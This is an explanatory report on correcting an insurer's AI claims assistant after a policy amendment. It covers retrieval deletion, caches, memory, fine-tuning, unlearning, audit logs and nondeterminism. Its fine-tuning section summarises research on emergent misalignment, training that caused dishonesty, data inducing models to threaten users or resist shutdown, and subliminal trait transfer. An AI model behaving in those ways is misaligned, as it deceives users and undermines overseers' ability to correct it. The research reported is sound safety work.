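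Deleting a file is less dependable than changing one. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that its indexing software detects changed files automatically but does not track deletions. Customers can mark files for deletion and remove them later, but they have to set this up before the first indexing run. This method does not work when one file produces several index entries, which can happen when software splits the file into chunks. Customers must then delete the entries directly. In a Microsoft forum question, *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree described a removed file that had disappeared from a first index but not from the final one. AWS also lets customers keep the embeddings after they delete a data source, so a leftover copy may result from a setting.

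Some systems have a model extract people, products and facts from the documents, then link them in a graph. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source frameworks of this kind. Five could delete a document, but none documented or tested whether the resulting graph matched one that had never contained it. Deletion is difficult when a model has written a summary from several documents at once, because the software can't remove one document's contribution without generating the summary again. When Allu deleted 10% of a collection of 11,402 passages, one framework needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours. Allu's own system, which keeps no merged summaries, took 14 seconds.

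The old clause can also remain in a cache, a store of earlier work that saves time and money. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes caches of the model's intermediate calculations, of search results and of finished answers. Caches of finished answers are the most dangerous here, because when a handler asks something close to an earlier question, the application may return the earlier answer without searching the documents. *FinCacheServe* (2026) proposes reusing an answer only if the document versions, the model and its settings are unchanged. A deployer without such a rule should empty the caches after each important edit.

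Stored memory is harder to correct because it often contains conclusions rather than copies. The insurer's assistant might have noted in the autumn that claims on homes empty for over 30 days are refused. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, tested this kind of problem with simulated records of a person's emails, meetings and tasks. The assistant stored facts based on the person's own definitions, such as a list of "important contacts", and then the definition changed. A memory system that never registered the change gave the right value 7.5% of the time, and one that flagged nearly every change and prompted the model to recalculate the value was right 6.7% of the time. The four open-weight models in the study got at most 25% of such values right, while ordinary code that applied the new definition got at least 91%. A stronger model given all the relevant records did almost as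 well as the code. For the insurer, deleting the old note is probably safer than telling the assistant to update it.

The system prompt is the easiest place to check, but it is also easy to forget. Somebody should search the prompt, letter templates, example letters and tool descriptions for "30 days" and the clause number. Naming the policy document in the prompt is better than quoting it, because every quotation is another copy to maintain. If the insurer had fine-tuned a model on past letters, the old limit might also persist in the model's weights, and editing documents would not remove it.

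The insurer can also use the dated copies kept for audits to restore an earlier version, as *RAGOps* (2025) notes. The archive has to stay outside the ordinary search. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that a system indexing its whole storage area, including version history, may retrieve superseded text alongside the current text.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model also has general knowledge from training, which may include typical exclusion clauses from other insurers. Several recent experiments found that models usually follow a supplied document when it conflicts with that knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting document in 94% to 100% of cases.

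Models tend to follow the documents they are given, which helps an insurer if its documents are correct but harms it if they are outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had been reversed. They asked models each question without documents, kept the questions a model answered correctly, and then supplied a genuine but outdated document. Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These comparisons used only about 50 questions per model, but the increase is too large to be explained by chance. More capable models were also misled by outdated documents. GPT-5.5 got 83 medical questions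 right without documents, but got 74 of them wrong when given a single outdated document for each question.

Many deployers write "answer only from the documents provided" in their system prompts. The instruction is still sensible for the insurer, because the model cannot have learned a private 60-day limit in training, but it makes an old chunk more harmful.

Ahmed and colleagues found a fairly easy precaution, which is to state in the old document when its guidance stopped applying. In 50 of the cases they kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. With the added statement, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A line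 in each old chunk such as "applies only to losses before 1 February" should therefore help more than a publication date. Changing the search to favour recent documents reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make the search favour the outdated document.

Handlers would be better protected if the assistant pointed out the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models false documents on 86 questions in psychology, economics and health. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without help. The models took multiple-choice tests on these questions and two existing sets. On all but one set, they adopted the document's answer in most cases, and they mentioned a conflict in only about a third of responses overall. GPT and Claude models kept their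 learned answer most often.

In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A superseded clause is plausible because it was correct until January. The researchers used no system prompt, and an instruction to report conflicts might raise these rates. That instruction would not help with a limit the model never learned, unless the input contains both versions of the clause.

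### Testing whether the amendment changed the answers

The insurer can check whether its edit worked by comparing answers before and after. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, used this approach in 28,500 tests on five sets of documents. Some of their changes should have altered the answer and others should not have. The systems reacted wrongly in 4.9% to 10.2% of tests on average, depending on the documents and the kind of test. When the researchers inserted a passage that contradicted the original, the rate was 11.5% to 27.6%. Their search normally supplied only one chunk, so a system that supplies more might do better or worse.

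For the exclusion clause, a claims specialist first writes fictional claims and decides the correct result for each under both versions of the store. The old version has only the 30-day clause, while the new version has both clauses, each marked with the dates it covers.

| Days empty | Date of loss | Expected with old store | Expected with new store | What the case checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
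| 45 | 10 February | Exclusion applies | Exclusion does not apply | The amendment took effect |
| 20 | 10 February | Exclusion does not apply | Exclusion does not apply | Valid claims still succeed |
| 90 | 10 February | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies | The exclusion itself survived |
| 45 | 20 January | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies | Old losses still get the old wording |

The test then goes as follows:

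1. Fix the model version, system prompt, settings and user account, and switch off memory and caches.
2. Run every case without any documents. If the model already gets a case right, that case cannot show that the document made the difference. A yes-or-no result is easy to guess, so the draft should also have to state the limit in days.
3. Run every case several times on a copy of the old store and several times on the new one, saving the retrieved chunks.
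4. Count the answers that should have changed and did, and the answers that should have stayed the same and did.
5. For each failure, read the chunks. If the 60-day clause is missing, the fault is in the store or the search. If it is there, paste it into the input on its own and try again.
6. Turn memory and caches back on and repeat the new-store cases from a handler's normal account.

Step 5 distinguishes between faults that look the same from outside the system. Kim and colleagues made changes both in the index and directly in the model's input. The two methods exposed largely different faults, so neither can replace the other. A customer of a packaged assistant can still run the cases before and after the edit, but will have more trouble finding the cause of a failure without access to the chunks.

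Steps 3 and 4 should be done on the same day, with tests alternating between the two stores, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on a set of construction insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no new version number. The difference was only two questions out of 58, but an insurer that tested its old store in March and its new one in April might have attributed such a gain to its own edit.

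Even if 20 different claims that should have changed all come out right, the insurer's 95% upper bound on the failure rate for similar claims is about 14%. Rerunning the same 20 claims shows whether the answers are stable, but does not add new cases.

A draft can be wrong even when the log shows the right clause, clearly dated, with no other version in the input. The insurer can control which documents the model receives, but it can only measure how well the model applies them. Simpson and colleagues gave models the full text of rules with exceptions to exceptions, a common structure in insurance. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It failed the other seven every time when each was repeated ten times, although most of these failures had disappeared by April. Simpson and colleagues sell a rules engine as the alternative,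 so they have an interest in the result.

However, their remedy is reasonable for the clause in this dispute. Ordinary code can look up the date of loss, choose the limit and compare it with 45 days, leaving the model to write the letter. An exclusion for failing to take "reasonable care" of the home is much harder to turn into code, so the insurer would still depend on the model to interpret it and the handler to check the result.

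## Why readable training examples do not reveal what a model will learn

A deployer can also change an AI system by fine-tuning the model. Suppose the insurer runs an open-weight model in-house and fine-tunes it on 10,000 past claim letters so that new drafts follow the company's style. Each example pairs a short description of a claim with the letter that a handler sent. The insurer's staff can read these examples, remove customers' names and search for the old 30-day limit on empty homes. These checks are useful because a model trained on hundreds of letters that cite the old limit may well keep citing it. But the letters can also change the model in ways that nobody would guess from reading them.

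### How fine-tuning changes the weights

For each example, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in the letter. The training software compares these probabilities with the real text and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the real text a low probability. It then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

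$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the full list of weights, ∇L is a list of slopes (one for each weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The software repeats this update with batch after batch of letters, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Training on each letter therefore makes small changes to many weights, and the changes from different letters add up in the same weights. In a model with only two weights, one letter might change them by +0.3 and −0.1 and another by −0.2 and +0.4, for a total change of +0.1 and +0.3. Nobody could work out each letter's contribution from those totals alone, because infinitely many pairs of changes produce them. A fine-tuned model can sometimes repeat a training letter word for word, but it does so through many weights acting together, and no single weight stores the letter.

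Changing all the weights takes a lot of computer memory. A common cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on set called an adapter. A model's weights sit in large tables, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for each table that LoRA changes:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W₀ is the frozen table, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the result. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The adapter is normally a separate file, so the insurer can remove it and recover the original model exactly.

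### Narrow training with broad effects

Anthropic found an unwanted effect of this kind in its model Claude Opus 4.7, which had training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8.

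Removing that training made the model worse at running a business. In a test by Andon Labs, models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The removed training may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions differ in other ways too. Anthropic refers to "training" rather than a dataset, so the material may have included practice in simulated environments as well as written examples. Outsiders cannot judge whether a careful reader would have noticed anything wrong without seeing the material.

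Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to coding, which they call emergent misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, such as deception or dangerous advice. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary from the journal's publisher, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

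A security engineer who read the training examples would have spotted the flaws in the code but would have had much less reason to expect the model's opinions about humanity to change.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation. One is that the training strengthens something like a misaligned persona already in the model. Another attributes the effect to the intent that the examples imply, since a person who hands over insecure code without warning may mean harm. Others attribute it to the training process itself. The paper also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different AI judge or threshold.

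The effect is also less regular than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, only two of which became consistently misaligned. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and did not appear with a set of number sequences that had caused it in earlier work. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training did cause misalignment, but seemingly minor properties of the data made a large difference. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on imperfect letters will probably not end up with a malevolent one, but it can't rule out smaller changes by reading the letters, because the same examples can affect different models differently.

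There is some evidence about where to look for such changes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers in one combination of subject and task, such as financial advice or summaries of medical text, and tested them on other combinations. Misalignment spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the subject made less difference. If that pattern holds for milder faults, a bad habit learned from home insurance letters is more likely to appear in motor insurance letters than in summaries of home policies.

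### Can experts predict the effect from the data?

Unlike insecure code, which looks suspicious, most of the data in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) looks ordinary. The study tested whether experts could predict the data's effects. It used an automated search to collect 6,575 sets of training examples, each with about 150 prompts and responses. Every set had made a small model show one of eight target behaviours more often than usual. The behaviours included threatening the user, resisting shutdown, favouring academic careers and writing as if from the nineteenth century. One set consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

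For the human test, Ye and colleagues chose 64 sets of training examples, eight for each behaviour. The sets varied in how natural they looked and in how hard AI models had found it to predict their effects. Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each read nine sets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would induce. They saw ten examples from each set and could open all 150. They looked beyond the first ten in 35% of trials. One of the nine sets was an attention check that openly displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong, which left 21 people and 168 predictions. The median time per prediction was 2.6 minutes.

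In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the training set induced. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, because many sets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. With 168 predictions, the margin of error is at least seven percentage points, so the researchers probably did better than chance, but not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was correct in 86% of trials on the same sets.

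Ye and colleagues adopted this scoring rule after the study, when they found out how many sets had more than one effect. Under the original rule, which counted only the behaviour the search had targeted, the researchers scored 21%, the model scored 57% and chance was 12.5%. These figures are probably the better guide. When the model missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets induced. Under the new rule, someone who always gave that answer without opening any files would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did.

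The insurer would not have a list of eight possible effects to work from, which would make its task harder. Its data might be easier to judge, though, because the search favoured data whose effects are hard to see, and most sets of claim letters were presumably not selected that way. The study therefore can't show how often ordinary training data has side effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. However, 72% of the sets had their effect in all five other models tested, so most of the effects were not quirks of one small model. The share was 53% among the sets whose effects three AI auditors had all failed to predict.

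### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In some experiments, a model learns a trait from training data that contains no visible trace of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, has a trait such as a love of owls, usually given to it in a system prompt. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard anything that is not a number. A second model, the student, starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains only on the numbers. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, found that students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after this training.

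The shared starting point partly explains this. The system prompt slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. A student with the same weights can match those changes by moving its weights towards a version of itself that loves owls. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If teacher and student share their original weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem covers only one such step, and fine-tuning takes many larger ones.

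*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences with meanings fixed in advance, which are closer to an insurer's letters than number sequences are. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully, several times each. An AI judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal.

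Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others attacked the teacher's favourite, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named that animal as its favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
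| Owl | +3.6 points (not statistically significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

For dolphins and eagles, the insults made almost no difference. Frequent mention of the animal does not explain the result, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly raise the preference. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, but no person independently checked their accuracy. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and nobody knows whether a tendency that matters to an insurer, such as refusing doubtful claims, would pass through paraphrases the same way.

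Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile and results from LoRA. In their tests on open-weight models with 10,000 number sequences, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

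In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (July 2026), Lawrence Feng replied that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. With a suitable rate, low-rank adapters picked up the trait from 10,000 examples, but the highest rank and full fine-tuning did not pick it up at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, the trait appeared at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning came close as the data grew towards a million examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports the effect at high ranks and in students with no adapter, after training on 100,000 number sequences.

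In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared two extremes, training all of a student model's weights and training only a rank-1 adapter, on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The fully trained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and the student with the adapter did so 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues were therefore right that the training method matters a great deal, but wrong that the effect needs LoRA. Even if it did, that would be little comfort to deployers, because many of them use small adapters trained on modest amounts of data.

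The need for a shared base model, meaning the same starting weights, has held up better. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes the original result that data from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of that model but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Feng and colleagues found transfer between different base models, but it was weak. A related method passes preferences between models more easily, through answers to ordinary instructions, but people and AI judges can often find subtle traces in its data by reading it.

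The insurer could easily meet the shared-base condition. If an open-weight model drafted the letters that handlers have been sending, and the insurer now fine-tunes the same model on those letters, teacher and student start with the same weights. They may also have the same system prompt.

### What a deployer can do before and after training

**Recording which model generated the data** takes little effort, and Gisler and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard. For each example, the insurer should note whether a person or a model wrote it, and for a model, the version and the system prompt. The prompt matters because it was the source of the trait in the animal experiments. The insurer can then leave out letters drafted by the model it is about to train, or at least test for traits they might carry. The record won't show whether any trait exists. For purchased data, its reliability depends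 on the seller, who may not know or disclose which base model a product is built on.

An organisation can check whether the model that generated the data has the trait. Askin and colleagues give a good reason to do this. In one of their set-ups, the student wrote its own practice text and a misaligned teacher only scored it, token by token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. Clean text therefore does not guarantee a well-aligned student if the teacher is misaligned. However, testers have to know what to look for, as Egan and colleagues point out. Testing the model also won't find faults in letters that people wrote.

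**Asking another model to predict the effects** costs little and seems to work better than asking an expert. But all 64 sets in the human study had side effects, so the study did not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about harmless data. Across the full collection, all three AI auditors missed the target behaviour in 20% of sets when choosing from the list of eight. Larger models were not reliably better. The insurer could reasonably use a model's predictions to decide what to test, but not to approve the data.

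A deployer with white-box access may eventually have a better option than reading the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Insurers cannot yet run this as a routine check.

**Testing after training** is the only one of these precautions that examines the model the insurer will use, so the insurer should do it even if it also takes the others. Some of the experiments suggest how to design the tests. The fine-tuned model should run with the system prompt that handlers will use, since a trait may appear under one prompt and almost vanish under another. The original model should answer the same questions for comparison. The questions should include open-ended requests as well as claim letters, because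 Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

Even a long series of sampled answers can miss a change in the model. In one of Feng's July experiments, the share of answers naming the cat stayed near zero for a thousand training steps, while the probability the model gave to "cat" rose steadily. The insurer can read these probabilities directly from a model it runs itself. It should also repeat the tests after every new round of training, even if that round uses the same letters.

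### Removing what a model has learned

Suppose the tests show that the fine-tuned model still applies the 30-day limit, or a customer asks the insurer to erase a letter that was among the examples. The insurer can delete the letter from its training folder in a moment, but this does not alter a single weight. After T training steps the weights are:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

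The letter contributed to some of the terms in the sum. Subtracting those terms would not be enough to undo its effect, even if somebody had saved them, because the slopes at each step depend on the weights that earlier steps had moved. If the software had skipped the letter at step 5, every later step would have been slightly different. The model may also have learned the same thing from other letters. If 400 letters cite the 30-day limit, removing one will hardly matter.

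Retraining without the unwanted examples is the most reliable remedy. This can be extremely expensive for a very large model, but the insurer only has to repeat the fine-tuning, by discarding the adapter and training a new one from the original weights on the corrected letters. The new adapter will contain nothing from the deleted letter, provided no copy or model-written paraphrase of it stayed in the data. Retraining the adapter does not change what the base model learned before the insurer downloaded it. It may also remove some useful behaviour, as happened when Anthropic dropped the business training.

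**Machine unlearning** tries to produce the model that would have existed without the unwanted letter, but without retraining from scratch. One simple version reverses the usual training step for that letter, so that the model's loss on it goes up, while continuing to train normally on letters the insurer wants to keep. The insurer can't compare the result with a model that never saw the letter unless it retrains, which would make unlearning unnecessary. It can check that the model has stopped repeating the letter, but this is weak evidence, because researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text by briefly fine-tuning a model on related material or by storing its weights at lower precision.

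Attempts to train away emergent misalignment raise a similar doubt. Askin and colleagues found that further training on good examples from almost any subject and task brought misaligned answers close to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found an equally quick recovery, but most of it came from differences in response length. Once the lengths were evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites tests by Dubiński and colleagues of three methods for reducing the problem. All three helped, but certain prompts, some entirely harmless, could still trigger misaligned answers. A model that passes the tests after such an attempt may therefore still be capable of misaligned behaviour.

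**Direct editing of weights** changes chosen weights by calculation. Egan and colleagues use it against subliminal learning, in a method that does not require anyone to know the trait in advance. They take several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should push all of them in much the same direction. The method averages the weight changes and plays down whatever varies between copies. This gives a direction, û, which the researchers can then remove from a weight change Δ:

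$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\hat u$$

The term in angle brackets measures the component of Δ along û, and α (unrelated to the α in LoRA) sets how much of that component to subtract. Setting α = 1 removes all of it. Much larger values exaggerate the trait, and the model starts to mention it in answers on other topics, which lets a person identify it. In tests on animal preferences, the method identified the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance.

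The insurer would find the method hard to use. The method needs access to the weights and several varied datasets from one teacher, but the insurer has a single collection of letters written by many people. The calculation also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so somebody has to interpret the result. Finally, the method removes a general tendency rather than erasing one customer's letter.

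Other editing methods target single facts. An engineer could adjust a small group of weights so that the model completes "the limit for unoccupied homes is" with "60 days". The edit may fail when a handler words the question differently, and it may not carry over to conclusions that depend on the limit, such as whether a home empty for 45 days has cover. A long series of edits can also damage unrelated abilities. This method is particularly unsuitable for the exclusion clause, because the model still needs to apply the 30-day limit to January losses.

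The insurer will find it easier to keep such facts out of the weights from the start. It can replace the limits and clause numbers in its training letters with blanks, so that the model learns mainly tone and layout. The document store or ordinary code can then supply the current figures, and the insurer doesn't have to retrain the model when a limit changes. It should still keep the original weights, the adapter, the exact training set and the settings, because it will need them if it ever has to retrain without a particular letter. With a hosted model, it depends on the provider for some of these. If the provider has retired the base model when the insurer needs to retrain, the insurer will have to fine-tune a different one and test it from scratch.

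## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

The insurer can rebuild its model from the original weights, adapter and training set, but these do not show what the assistant did with a particular claim. For that, the insurer needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, versions, actions and outputs. Much of this material is temporary. The application combines the system prompt, the chunks and the handler's words for a single request, then discards the result. If it doesn't save a copy on 3 March, the insurer may not be able to recover that text in April.

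### A record of the disputed letter

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar dispute at an imaginary bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice on mortgages and later learns that the recommended product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings were in use at the time, and who approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

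The table shows what the insurer's record could contain if the application sends the model only the top-ranked chunk, as in the earlier cosine similarity example.

| Field | Entry for 3 March | What the insurer could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and permissions | Handler 217, 10:42, household claims; list of folders the handler could open | Whether a colleague would have got the same documents |
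| System prompt | Template 14, full text; contains no day limit | Whether the prompt quoted the old limit |
| Request | "Draft a reply to this claim", with notes that the home was empty for 45 days | Whether the handler had asked for a refusal |
| Stored memory | None added | Whether an old note supplied the limit |
| Retrieved chunks | Clause 4, version 3 (30 days), score 0.90, sent; clause 4, version 4 (60 days), score 0.80, not sent | Which wording the model received |
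| Model and settings | Dated version requested and returned; temperature 0; other defaults unknown | Which model to use in a rerun |
| Tool calls | Claims database, date of loss, returned 10 February | Whether the model had the wrong date |
| Filters | Input and output passed unaltered | Whether a filter changed the draft |
| Output and human changes | Full draft, refusing under a 30-day limit; handler changed the greeting and approved at 10:51 | Whether the model or the handler wrote the refusal |

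From this record, the insurer can tell where the old wording came from. The search ranked the old clause above the new one, the application sent only the old one, and the handler approved the draft without noticing. The insurer should make the search choose clauses by date of loss. It can also use the log to find every other draft that received version 3 for a loss on or after 1 February.

Suppose the record gave the file and clause number but not the version. The draft's 30-day limit would suggest that the search had supplied the old clause, but the model could also have received the new clause and used a limit it had learned in training. Fixing the search would help only in the first case. The insurer could still pay the claim under the 60-day wording, but it would not know what to repair or which other letters to check.

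The unsent result is also worth saving, because its score of 0.80 proves that the new clause was in the index on 3 March. Without that entry, an auditor could not tell a low ranking from a failed sync.

The record should hold the text of each chunk or point to an archived copy that nobody can overwrite, because a file name alone leads only to the file's current contents. It should also distinguish "none" and "unknown" from a blank. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which sent repeated requests to six commercial AI services, is a good example. It lists the time of the calls, the address of each service, the model name requested, the name returned and the settings sent. It records the default settings for choosing words as unknown because the services do not disclose them.

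Some facts, such as who approved template 14 or uploaded the new clause, need recording only when they change. Ojewale and colleagues put approvals and exceptions, each with an owner, a reason and a scope, in the same trail as technical events. A reviewer can then see whether a template went live before anyone approved it.

### Reconstructing, replaying and explaining

Reconstructing the decision means using the record to establish what happened on 3 March. Replaying it means sending the same input to the model again. Explaining it means finding out why the model turned that input into that draft. An audit trail mainly supports reconstruction. Ojewale and colleagues write that trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

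A replay has to use the saved input, because a fresh request in April would search April's index with the permissions of whoever is asking. Even then, the new draft may differ from the old one, which would not prove that somebody had falsified the record.

Replays can still provide some evidence about causes. The insurer could run the March input 20 times with the old clause and 20 times with the new one. If the model refuses with the old clause but never with the new one, the choice of clause almost certainly makes the difference in such runs, and probably did on 3 March. The insurer would not know how the model used the clause internally.

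### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A model gives every possible next token a score, *z*. Software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The scores can't be divided by zero, so at "temperature zero" the software picks the token with the highest score. The same input should then always give the same output, provided it always produces the same scores.

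In practice the scores vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the main cause is not the one engineers often blamed, which is that a graphics chip's parallel calculations may finish in a different order each time. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results every time.

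The main cause is variation in other customers' traffic. Providers save money by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip divides up and orders the additions. The laboratory explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably, and that other types of processor have the same problem. The insurer's draft could therefore depend slightly on how busy the service was at 10:42.

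A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. If "30" scores 5.0001 and "60" scores 5.0000, a rounding change of 0.0002 can reverse the order, and the model then writes the rest of the letter to fit that number. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a matching pattern at temperatures above zero, with significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible variation for those near 0 or 1. If the model received both versions of the clause and scored the two limits almost equally, its answer could change between runs. A model that received only the old clause would probably give the same limit nearly every time, though perhaps in different words.

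*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, distinct outputs made up about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for a small Llama model. Both models are old, and the outputs shared most of their words. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new output.

Some models ignore the temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature for the company's reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. Two identical requests in June 2026 produced reasoning that differed in length by about 13%. A log entry of "temperature 0" therefore records the setting the application requested, which the model may not have applied.

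Engineers can remove variation from batching by making each calculation add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the laboratory's tests, as summarised in a post on OpenAI's developer forum also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero before the fix, and only one after it. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why deployers mostly use this method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, based on scheduling requests and padding batches to a fixed shape.

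An insurer with its own open-weight model could choose one of these methods, but it would have to start using it before the dispute. If the March draft came from an ordinary run, switching to repeatable calculations in April would give the same answer every time, but that answer could differ from the draft.

### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model. It prevents the provider from switching the insurer to a newer model under a general name such as "latest", and it means the insurer knows which version to request for a replay. In the lottery-number study, one service returned the requested name, "mistral-large-latest", so the log of that call is accurate but does not identify a fixed version.

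Pinning does not fix the batch size, the chips or the low-level software that performs the calculations. It also relies on the provider to keep the model behind the pinned name unchanged, which a deployer can check only by testing. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with AI, treats pinning as one of several precautions. It also compares methods on the same day, repeats each run with several random seeds, and reruns the comparison on an open-weight model to avoid depending on a provider.

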